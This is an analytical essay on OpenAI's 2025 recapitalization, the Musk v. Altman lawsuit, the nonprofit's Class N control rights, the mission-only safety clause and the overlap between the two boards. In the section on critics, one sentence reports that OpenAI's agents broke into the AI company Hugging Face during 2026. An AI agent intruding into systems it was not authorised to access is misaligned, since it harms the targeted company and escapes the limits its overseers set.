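- **Powers.** The nonprofit managed the old company. A controlling stockholder normally just elects directors and votes on a few major transactions, and press reports suggested that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss directors.
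- **Enforcement.** The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they could reach the PBC only as far as the nonprofit's own powers reached.

Weak duties for directors would also make the nonprofit's powers less effective, even if those powers were strong. Suppose the PBC's directors release a model early because they think their duty to balance the interests requires it, and the nonprofit dismisses them. Their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same decision. The campaigners therefore asked for a certificate of incorporation that made the mission the directors' primary duty, along with either an explicit power to dismiss directors and executives or some other independent means of enforcement.

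They were right that the word "control" settled very little. The negotiations continued for almost six more months, and in October Taylor acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of them.

### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to stop OpenAI in court. He sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. By January 2026 he was accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft of interfering with a contract, helping others breach their duties and unjust enrichment, according to the court's order on FindLaw.

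Musk first had to show that he had standing, the right to bring the case. American law does not usually let a donor sue a charity for misusing a gift, because the money is no longer the donor's. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that he could enforce it.

In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the conversion while the case went on. Law360 reported that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and that there was evidence Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She still offered him an early trial because of the public interest at stake. If his gifts had created a trust, she wrote, "the balance of equities would certainly tip" towards him, which Fortune (2025) took as a strong hint that she would then block the plan. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School thought the judge had seen a possible trust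 and a possible "serious flaw" in the plan but wanted more evidence before taking the extreme step of blocking it, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

OpenAI tried to end the case before trial, arguing among other things that Musk had donated through an intermediary. In January 2026 the judge rejected that argument and sent the case to a jury, Bloomberg Government reported. She dismissed only some of the claims against Microsoft.

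The trial began in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. The judge had split it into one stage on the defendants' liability and another on remedies, and had limited the jury to an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). The claims rested on principles of fairness, called equity, that judges traditionally apply without a jury. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

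On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge immediately accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the jurors had to decide whether any harm to Musk came before August 2021, August 2022 or November 2021, depending on the claim. These dates appear to reflect time limits of two or three years, counted back from August 2024, when Musk filed the federal case, and November 2024, when he amended his complaint.

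Time limits of this kind are hard on donors to a charity that changes step by step. OpenAI created and publicly announced its capped-profit company in 2019. If a donor had sued that year, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and had broken no promise. By 2024, when OpenAI proposed to end that control, it was too late for a donor to sue over the whole series of changes. Musk is not a very sympathetic example, since he knew OpenAI's plans from the inside and had proposed taking control of it himself in 2018. But a small donor who knew only what OpenAI announced could run into the same problem.

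### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal, saying the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities". The jury ruled only on timing, so the verdict does not really set such a precedent.

By October 2026 Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Parts of the lawsuit are still pending, and a party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted it, according to Mondaq. The xAI appeal mentioned in some reports from the summer of 2026 concerns a different case, about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

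An appeal would be difficult because whether Musk sued in time is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings. DW reported that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The advisory jury might complicate matters a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that a jury can make the outcome look more legitimate, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The higher court would instead review the order of 20 May, in which the judge adopted the verdict as her own.

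The remaining claims are mostly about competition, and a ruling on them would not decide what OpenAI's directors owe to humanity. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them. The judge has expressed doubts about this, given how fierce competition in AI is. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the entire dispute.

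### Attorneys general and private plaintiffs

The verdict means that Musk cannot use his early donations to undo OpenAI's structure, unless an appeal court disagrees. It does not decide whether other donors could. In January 2026 the judge let a donor's claim go to trial on the theory that he had attached terms to his gift. That ruling is encouraging for donors, but a ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. No one in the case tried to establish that an ordinary member of the public could sue.

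Even a victory for Musk would have protected humanity only indirectly. He sought to enforce his own terms as a donor, including open source, and those might conflict with the mission. If publishing a powerful model's code would let criminals use it to build weapons, the mission would count against publishing it, whatever a donor had been promised in 2015. Musk also ran a competitor that stood to benefit if OpenAI lost, so it was doubtful that he should be the one to decide when to sue and what settlement to accept.

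An attorney general has no such stake and can enforce the charity's purpose as a whole. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so Bonta would still have had time to challenge the 2019 changes, even though Musk had sued too late. The two attorneys general's offices helped keep the nonprofit in control within months and without a trial, while Musk lost after more than two years in court.

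Musk's lawsuit was still useful to the public because it brought out the founders' emails and a good deal of sworn testimony, while the attorneys general had negotiated in private. A private plaintiff can force a company to answer questions under oath when a public official would prefer to reach an agreement. The judge's March 2025 warning about the conversion came during the attorneys general's negotiations and probably helped them.

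The public has no comparable way to make an attorney general act. Not For Private Gain recorded that, after the restructuring, Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Both are elected politicians with many other duties, and their successors may be less interested.

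## October 2025: what the recapitalization gave the nonprofit and the investors

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. In return, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, called the restructuring agreements. It signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware issued a statement with nearly the same terms. Some of the conditions also appear in the operating company's new certificate of incorporation, which Fried and Reiter quote at length.

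| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | 100 times the investment for the first investors, less for later ones | None |
| Value above the old cap | Went to the nonprofit | Goes to all stockholders in proportion to their shares |
| Duty of the people running the operating company | Mission ahead of profit | Mission only on safety and security issues; otherwise a balance of stockholders, affected people and the mission |
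| Power to appoint them | The nonprofit managed the company itself | The nonprofit appoints every director |
| Nonprofit's ownership | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | About 26% at closing, plus a warrant |
| Microsoft's ownership | 49% of OpenAI Global, LLC, with a cap | About 27% at closing |
| Employees and other investors | Capped stakes | About 47% at closing |
| Rights to AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

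Microsoft's 27% stake is not comparable to its earlier 49%, because only the 49% came with a limit on profit. The nonprofit still chooses all the directors, although others own 74% of the company. Fortune (2026) treated that share as control when it wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control".

### What replaced the profit cap

The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It received ordinary shares that OpenAI valued at $130 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company.

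Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the total the old caps would have allowed, but suppose it was $1 trillion. The table compares the nonprofit's reported 2% stake and its right to any returns above the caps with a 26% stake.

| OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
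| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | about $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit is better off with the new shares until the total reaches about $1.3 trillion, and worse off after that. The recapitalization gives it far more money to spend if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, but leaves humanity a much smaller share if OpenAI has the enormous success it designed the cap for.

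The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number will increase with the price. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year. OpenAI expects the shares and warrant together to make the nonprofit the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success. That may depend on the warrant, because Microsoft owned a slightly larger stake than the nonprofit at closing. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring.

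Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objected that the warrant might lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. That seems slightly off, because OpenAI describes the warrant as depending on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra. But the warrant does give the nonprofit an incentive to avoid any decision that would permanently lower the price.

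### Class N stock

The nonprofit's power over the operating company comes from its Class N stock, which nobody else holds. The stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Fried and Reiter report that a single Class N share carries a majority of the votes in director elections. The nonprofit could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. It would lose control if it gave up the Class N stock, but only its own directors can decide to do that.

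The operating company also needs the nonprofit's written consent to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell material assets, or make a deal that counts as a liquidation, which usually includes a sale of the whole company;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue other stock with a vote on directors, with some exceptions, such as certain shares used to pay for acquisitions;
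- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that would hurt the nonprofit, as holder of the Class N stock, more than other stockholders.

These rights protect the nonprofit's position but cover few of the company's day-to-day decisions. The company can set prices, lobby against a law or sign a contract with an army without the nonprofit's consent, unless the decision raises a safety or security issue. Before 2025 the nonprofit managed the company and could have made any of these decisions itself. Now its main remedy for a decision it dislikes is to replace the directors who made it.

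Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that Schizer, testifying for Musk, found that new bylaws require two-thirds of the operating company's non-employee directors to agree. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit board was enough. In early September 2026 the operating board had nine members, of whom only Altman was an employee, so six of the other eight would have had to vote against him. The nonprofit could first replace directors who refused, but this would give the chief executive's supporters more time to organise.

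### Notice to the attorneys general

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these steps:

- a change of control of the operating company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a material reduction in the Class N rights;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

Delaware also receives advance notice of major changes in governance.

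The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general enough time to ask a court to stop an action, but no power to veto it. The period starts only when the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general hires.

Some steps, such as the operating company selling one valuable division without a change of control, need the nonprofit's consent but no formal notice to officials. Officials could still hear of such a plan beforehand, because senior people from the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year.

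### Whether investors can remove directors

OpenAI's summary of its structure says that the nonprofit can replace the operating company's directors at any time. It does not mention that the certificate also lets other stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote.

Lawyers disagree about whose shares count. Fried and Reiter read the rule as requiring two-thirds of the votes that the nonprofit does not hold. Not For Private Gain reads it as requiring two-thirds of all stockholders' votes, so the nonprofit's own shares make removal harder. If each ordinary share carries one vote, removal at closing would have needed about 49% of all shares on Fried and Reiter's reading and 67% on Not For Private Gain's. Microsoft alone could have blocked it under either reading, although later share sales may have changed that.

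Fried and Reiter think investors' power to remove directors has "little bite", because the nonprofit can immediately fill the empty seat with another person of its choice. *Not For Private Gain* warns that investors could use the power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter are right that investors cannot take control of the board this way. But investors could publicly dismiss three members of a nine-member board each year, which gives directors who want to keep their seats a reason not to provoke them. Investors could not remove directors under the 2019 structure.

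### If OpenAI goes public

OpenAI filed papers in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. It now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

The California memorandum does not mention an IPO. The nonprofit keeps its Class N rights for as long as it holds the stock, so a listing would not end them automatically. A listed company can have a special class of shares that lets a few holders keep control, as Meta does. OpenAI might also need the nonprofit's consent to sell the public any shares that carry a vote on directors, which would let the nonprofit set conditions.

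Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO. The bigger risk may come while OpenAI is preparing to list, when banks and large investors could argue that the shares would sell for more if the nonprofit gave up some of its power. Earlier investors applied similar pressure when they made their funding conditional on OpenAI simplifying its capital structure. The nonprofit's directors could refuse. If they agreed, the attorneys general would have 21 days to respond.

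A listing would also let much smaller investors sue over how directors balance the different interests. Investors now need 2% of the shares to sue, which would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation Mint gives for OpenAI's latest funding round. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Fried and Reiter note that directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay damages, but even a weak lawsuit takes time and money to fight.

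### The mission-only clause

On safety and security issues, the certificate requires the operating company's directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain regards this clause as the most important condition that the attorneys general obtained.

The clause protects directors who follow it more than it restrains those who don't. Directors who comply have met their fiduciary duties and have no liability, so an investor who lost money because of a delayed release would have almost no case. A director who privately considers the share price is hard to detect, and investors are unlikely to sue directors for putting investors first. The nonprofit could replace the directors, and the attorneys general could press it to do so or argue that OpenAI had broken the restructuring agreements.

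Suppose OpenAI has a new model that would earn $2 billion in its first year. Its testers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will help someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. Six more months of work would remove most of that risk but cost $1 billion in revenue.

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, the directors could count the $2 billion as a gain for stockholders and weigh it against the risk. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do this, and they must also ignore the nonprofit's financial gain as a stockholder.

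But the directors may still bring up the money as a way to serve the mission. The mission in the certificate includes "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", and $2 billion would pay for a lot of research. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to make AGI safe, or that a less careful rival will win the customers if OpenAI waits. The clause does not forbid either argument, and sometimes one of them may be true.

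If directors accepted the research argument every time, the clause would have no effect, because OpenAI could spend any profit on research. They should therefore ask how much the mission would lose from the delay. The delay in this example costs $1 billion, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it could probably pay for the same research with other money. They should also ask whether the research would prevent more harm than the early release might cause. The argument would be much stronger if OpenAI were about to run out of money and had no other way to raise it.

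The clause at least requires directors to explain what good the money would do, and for whom. A written record of their reasons would make the clause easier to enforce. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require the Safety and Security Committee to keep such records for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### Prices, advertising and the limits of the clause

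Suppose OpenAI could earn the same $2 billion by showing advertisements to free ChatGPT users. If this raises no safety or security issue, the directors may count the money as a gain for stockholders. They must balance it against the interests of users and the mission, but Fried and Reiter note that the directors could weight all three equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. The nonprofit has no veto over the decision.

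A decision about advertising or prices can also affect safety. Advertising might give OpenAI a reason to keep distressed teenagers talking to ChatGPT longer. A low price for a model that finds flaws in software would attract criminals as well as honest customers. Directors must first decide whether such a choice is a "safety and security issue", because that determines whether they can consider investors' profits and whether the nonprofit's committee has a say.

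The memorandum does not define the term, and specifies only that the clause applies to everything the Safety and Security Committee does as a committee. This is close to circular, because the committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security". The contract that sets out the right and a September 2024 board resolution on the committee's powers may be more precise, but OpenAI has published neither.

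Fried and Reiter expect the clause to apply widely, since many AI projects raise safety questions. Not For Private Gain is less confident and regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying. Many decisions that affect safety could be classed as either safety or commercial matters, including whether to oppose a new safety law, reduce the number of testers or promise investors a launch date. If the directors treat a launch date as purely commercial, OpenAI may sign contracts that depend on it before the committee reviews the model.

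The directors have reason to prefer a narrow reading because it leaves more decisions to the company's managers and lets directors consider profit more often. A narrow reading harms members of the public, who cannot sue. Unless an attorney general objects, OpenAI's directors will probably decide for themselves what the words mean.

### The nonprofit as a large stockholder

Not For Private Gain estimated in September 2026 that the nonprofit's shares were worth close to $200 billion. It used the $852 billion valuation from the March funding round and a stake of about 22%, since new shares may have diluted the nonprofit's holding to that level. At the more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth more than $270 billion.

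With this much wealth in OpenAI shares, the nonprofit could lose a lot of money by being cautious. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's share price by 5%, a $200 billion stake would lose $10 billion. The 2% stake reported under the old structure would have lost less than $1 billion in the same fall from an $852 billion valuation. Directors who believe that the nonprofit's grants save lives might hesitate to lose $10 billion for a small reduction in risk, even though none of the money is theirs. The mission-only clause does not solve this problem, because they can honestly believe that the grants serve the mission.

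The nonprofit could reduce the conflict by selling ordinary shares. It would keep control through its Class N stock and would have money for grants whatever happened to OpenAI. Selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares in an unlisted company would be difficult, but an IPO would make it easier.

So far the nonprofit has spent slowly. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society against AI's dangers, but gave no timetable. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That month it also named OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on resilience and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, to lead its work on health.

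Not For Private Gain approved of the hires and the choice of causes but criticised the pace of spending. The planned $1 billion is less than 1% of the nonprofit's wealth, while a private foundation would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because most foundations can sell their investments more easily. Still, Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a charity that exists to make AGI beneficial has little reason to save its money.

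The campaigners also questioned whether some of the nonprofit's spending should have come from the operating company. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that helps American workers adapt to AI. By contrast, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If the operating company would have paid anyway, the nonprofit's contribution saved investors money and did nothing more for the public.

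The operating company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board decides. These terms could help the nonprofit supervise the company as well as make grants. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the operating company "ensures safety". His description fits the abandoned December 2024 plan better than the restructuring agreements, which gave the nonprofit's committee power over safety decisions.

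### The critics and OpenAI's reply

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but said it was much better than the original plan. In its 2026 review, the group found that OpenAI was meeting many of its specific commitments, or at least that no public evidence showed otherwise. But it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause because of security failures that year, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Those failures are good evidence of poor safety practices, but they do not show that directors put profit first. *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreements, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

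Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the result of the recapitalization as largely consistent with the status quo. Fried and Reiter also find the old and new structures very similar apart from the profit cap, since the same self-appointed group still controls the company. But Not For Private Gain calls the change a "significant downgrade" because the nonprofit no longer manages the business.

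This change matters more when the two boards share fewer directors. While most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the operating company's board, they can still make nearly any decision they could make before, though under different duties. If the boards had different members, the nonprofit's directors would have much less power than those who served before 2025.

On the day of the recapitalization, Taylor said that OpenAI still has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". This claim has some support. According to Fried and Reiter, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can dismiss the people who guard its mission, while OpenAI's investors cannot remove the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI also argues that the nonprofit's shares help the mission and commercial success "advance together". The shares do give the nonprofit more money for grants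 when the company succeeds, but the public needs the nonprofit's control most when the mission and commercial success conflict.

### The yearly report

Delaware does not require public benefit corporations to report to the public, but the attorneys general made the operating company promise a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

OpenAI had published no such report by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The group expected the first one soon, because a year would have passed in late October. The memorandum sets no date for the report and few requirements for its content. As Ebrahim (2026) points out, the board decides what to report. OpenAI could probably meet the requirement with a list of hospitals and schools that use ChatGPT.

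Not For Private Gain asked for information that would be more useful for judging the nonprofit's control: the contract language on safety and security, details of when the committee had delayed a release, and figures for the committee's staff and funding. It also asked how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI. With this information, members of the public would have a better chance of persuading an attorney general to act.

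## Since October 2025: the same directors on both boards

When the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit had nine directors, and eight of them also sat on the board of the operating company. The exception was Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The nonprofit board has since grown to eleven directors, nine of whom sit on both boards.

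| From | On both boards | On the nonprofit board only |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Bret Taylor (chairman), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Larry Summers | Zico Kolter |
| November 2025 | The same people without Summers | Kolter |
| July 2026 | Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Kolter |
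| September 2026 | The same nine people | Kolter, Paul Christiano |

Nobody sits on the operating board alone. Everyone who votes there also votes on the nonprofit board.

### Three new directors

Summers left over his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (2025). The nonprofit did not add anyone until 21 July 2026, when it announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince is chief executive of BNY, an American financial company, and was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs.

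Taylor said the two new directors' experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people around the world, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. These explanations could both be right. Both men have experience of charities, and Vélez and his wife run a philanthropic organisation for education and democratic governance. But it is less clear why a charity concerned with AGI needed two bankers at once than why a company about to list its shares would want them on its board.

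Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit laboratory, and became an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has kept the government post but will not help evaluate AI models there or take part in any matter involving OpenAI. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

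Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the operating board. The nonprofit made the appointment, so its account is the better evidence.

The difference matters because the attorneys general had required the nonprofit, within a year of the recapitalization, to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the operating board. Christiano's appointment appears to have met this condition seven weeks before the deadline of 28 October 2026.

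OpenAI had said it would meet the condition by having an existing director give up their vote on the operating board. Instead it added a new director to the nonprofit board, and no existing director gave up a vote. If one of the eight directors who remained after Summers left had given up that vote, and nobody else had joined, two of the eight would have been nonprofit-only directors, or 25%. The actual board has two out of eleven, or 18%. The condition sets a number of nonprofit-only directors and not a proportion, so the nonprofit could add ten more directors to both boards and still comply.

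### Whose votes a removal would need

The nonprofit's main power over the operating company is that it can use its Class N stock to replace the company's directors. The nonprofit's board decides whether to do so, and nine of the eleven people voting would be judging themselves or their colleagues.

The next table assumes that a simple majority decides and that every director votes.

| From | Nonprofit directors | Votes needed | Votes from nonprofit-only directors | Votes needed from directors on both boards |
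|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| November 2025 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 of 9 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 of 9 |

Kolter and Christiano have two of the six votes they would need to remove directors from the operating board. If that board approved a plan seven to two that Kolter and Christiano both thought betrayed the mission, and the two dissenters sided with them, they would have four votes out of eleven. They would still have to persuade two of the seven directors who approved the plan to vote for removing all seven, including themselves.

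But if the operating board splits five to four, the four dissenters and the two nonprofit-only directors have six of the nonprofit board's eleven votes, enough to replace all five members of the majority. Before September 2026 this was impossible, because four dissenters and Kolter would have had only five of ten votes. Christiano's vote therefore adds more to the nonprofit's power than his share of the board suggests, but only when the directors on both boards are already deeply divided.

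Even if a director facing removal chose not to vote, six of the ten remaining directors would still have to agree. The nonprofit board could also hand the decision to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, but only a majority of the full board could set up that committee.

The attorneys general did not require either change that would give the nonprofit-only directors a majority. Four of the nine directors on both boards would have to leave the operating board, or the nonprofit would have to add eight more directors who, like Christiano, serve only on its board.

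The nine directors can also vote out Kolter and Christiano, who therefore depend for their seats on the people they are supposed to check. If that happened, the attorneys general would certainly notice, and OpenAI would need two replacements to keep its agreement with them, but the nine would choose those replacements.

### Full loyalty to both

Delaware law allows a person to be a director of two companies at once. The leading case on such directors' duties is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal, a company that owned 50.5% of UOP, bought out the remaining stockholders at $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study found that buying the shares at up to $24 would still be a good investment for Signal, but the two men did not show it to UOP's other directors. The extra $3 a share would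 have been worth about $17 million to UOP's minority stockholders.

The court held that directors of two companies owe undiluted loyalty to each, and can't excuse a bad deal for one by pointing to their duty to the other. They may stay out of the deal or leave it to independent directors who bargain at arm's length. Otherwise they must do what is best for both companies. The court thought the case might have ended differently if UOP had used a committee of independent directors to negotiate with Signal.

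Directors of a wholly owned subsidiary have an easier task because they may run it for the parent's benefit. OpenAI's directors cannot do this because other stockholders own about three-quarters of the operating company.

The rule in *Weinberger* applies most directly to deals between the nonprofit and the operating company. Suppose the operating company offered to buy back $20 billion of the nonprofit's shares. The nonprofit would want a high price, and the other stockholders a low one. The nonprofit could ask Kolter and Christiano to negotiate for it, but the operating company has no director who is free of duties to the nonprofit, so it would have to appoint one or show that the price was fair. The lenient legal test for decisions by a PBC's directors might not help, because it protects only disinterested directors. Delaware made such deals easier to defend in 2025, but mainly where directors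 or stockholders without a conflict have approved them.

On safety and security issues, the mission-only clause should keep the two duties from conflicting.

Other commercial decisions are harder. Both companies in *Weinberger* existed to make money for stockholders, so a fair price could satisfy the directors' duties to each. At OpenAI, one duty is to a mission and the other is to balance interests that include those of investors, so a fair price can't satisfy both. For example, as operating directors, the nine may approve a plan to charge hospitals much more for a medical model because it would bring in a lot of money, even if it does little for the mission. They must then ask, as directors of the nonprofit, whether the mission would be better off with different people on the operating board.

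However, the law seldom forces the nine directors to breach one duty to meet the other. A PBC's directors can choose how much weight to give each interest, so they could give the mission as much weight as the balance allows and still meet both duties. But as members of the operating board, they have no obligation to put the mission first outside safety and security.

### Why OpenAI wanted the overlap

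OpenAI says its directors sit on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and commercial success advance together. Two separate boards could disagree about basic strategy, and the nonprofit would have few ways to settle the disagreement other than dismissing people. A single group can discuss a decision once, with the same facts, and act quickly.

Information is a serious concern, given Toner's complaints about how little the old board was told, but a director can know as much as the operating board's members without having a vote on that board. Under a condition described by the Delaware Department of Justice, Kolter may attend every meeting of the operating board and its committees as an observer. He must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, and anything else they get on safety and security.

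The condition gives these rights to Kolter as chair of the safety committee. Christiano is also an observer, but the nonprofit's announcement does not describe what he may see or which meetings he may attend.

A better argument for overlap is that the nonprofit no longer manages the operating company, so its directors must also sit on the operating board to vote on most of the company's decisions before they become final.

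This argument supports some overlap, but much less than there is. Four or five shared directors could take the nonprofit's concerns to the operating board and bring back information from it, while leaving most of the nonprofit board free to judge how the company was doing.

### Approving one's own decisions

Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the power to appoint and remove operating directors would be strong if the people holding it were loyal only to the mission, but "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. The campaigners doubted that even conscientious, well-informed directors could keep track of which organisation they were serving from one decision to the next. They did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

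That doubt seems reasonable. A director who has spent months on a plan for the operating company, heard the objections and voted for it is unlikely to reconsider it when sitting on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's consent rights have the same weakness. If the operating board wanted to sell material assets, the people who proposed the sale would have nine of the eleven votes on whether to allow it. For the most important changes, the 21 days' notice to the attorneys general may be a more useful safeguard than the nonprofit's consent.

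The attorneys general were aware of the difficulty and required annual training for everyone on both boards about the duties they owe in each role. The operating company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, according to Not For Private Gain. So an officer of the company helps teach the directors when their duty to the nonprofit might require them to act against the company's commercial interests. The training could still be good, and the outside lawyers may make it somewhat more independent of the company. No one has publicly confirmed that it has taken place, though OpenAI would not normally announce such a thing.

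Separate legal advice would probably help more than a yearly class. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit board has its own lawyers, but the answer isn't public. If the same lawyers advise both boards, they have the same divided loyalty as the directors. Toner said one of the company's lawyers put pressure on her board in November 2023. A board in that position needs a lawyer who doesn't work for the company to tell it what it is entitled to do.

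The nonprofit also has no chief executive. It announced a search in March 2026 but had named nobody by mid-year, Inside Philanthropy reported, though it had hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations. A chief executive who worked only for the nonprofit could prepare its board's papers, question the company's account of events and remind the nine directors to serve the nonprofit when acting as its board. For now the nonprofit depends on people who have other jobs, nine of whom also help to run the company.

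### The directors' other businesses

The restructuring agreements require a majority of the operating board to be independent. Directors who work for the company or belong to its management do not count as independent. Any other director does if, "in the determination of the PBC Board", they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC Board is the operating board, so it judges the independence of its own members.

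OpenAI describes Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed these three among six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Investments including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
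| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Its Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | OpenAI customer |
| Vince | Chief executive of BNY | OpenAI customer |

All six sit on both boards. If none of them counted as independent, the operating board would have only three independent directors out of nine (Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman), and it needs five. If only Altman is excluded, it has eight. Whether the board meets the condition therefore depends almost entirely on how strictly it judges its own members' independence.

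The campaigners rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point. That may be harsh, because the agreement lets the board decide which directors qualify, and the board has presumably done so. The condition itself is weak, but the attorneys general accepted it. They could have specified which business ties disqualify a director, or asked someone outside the company to decide.
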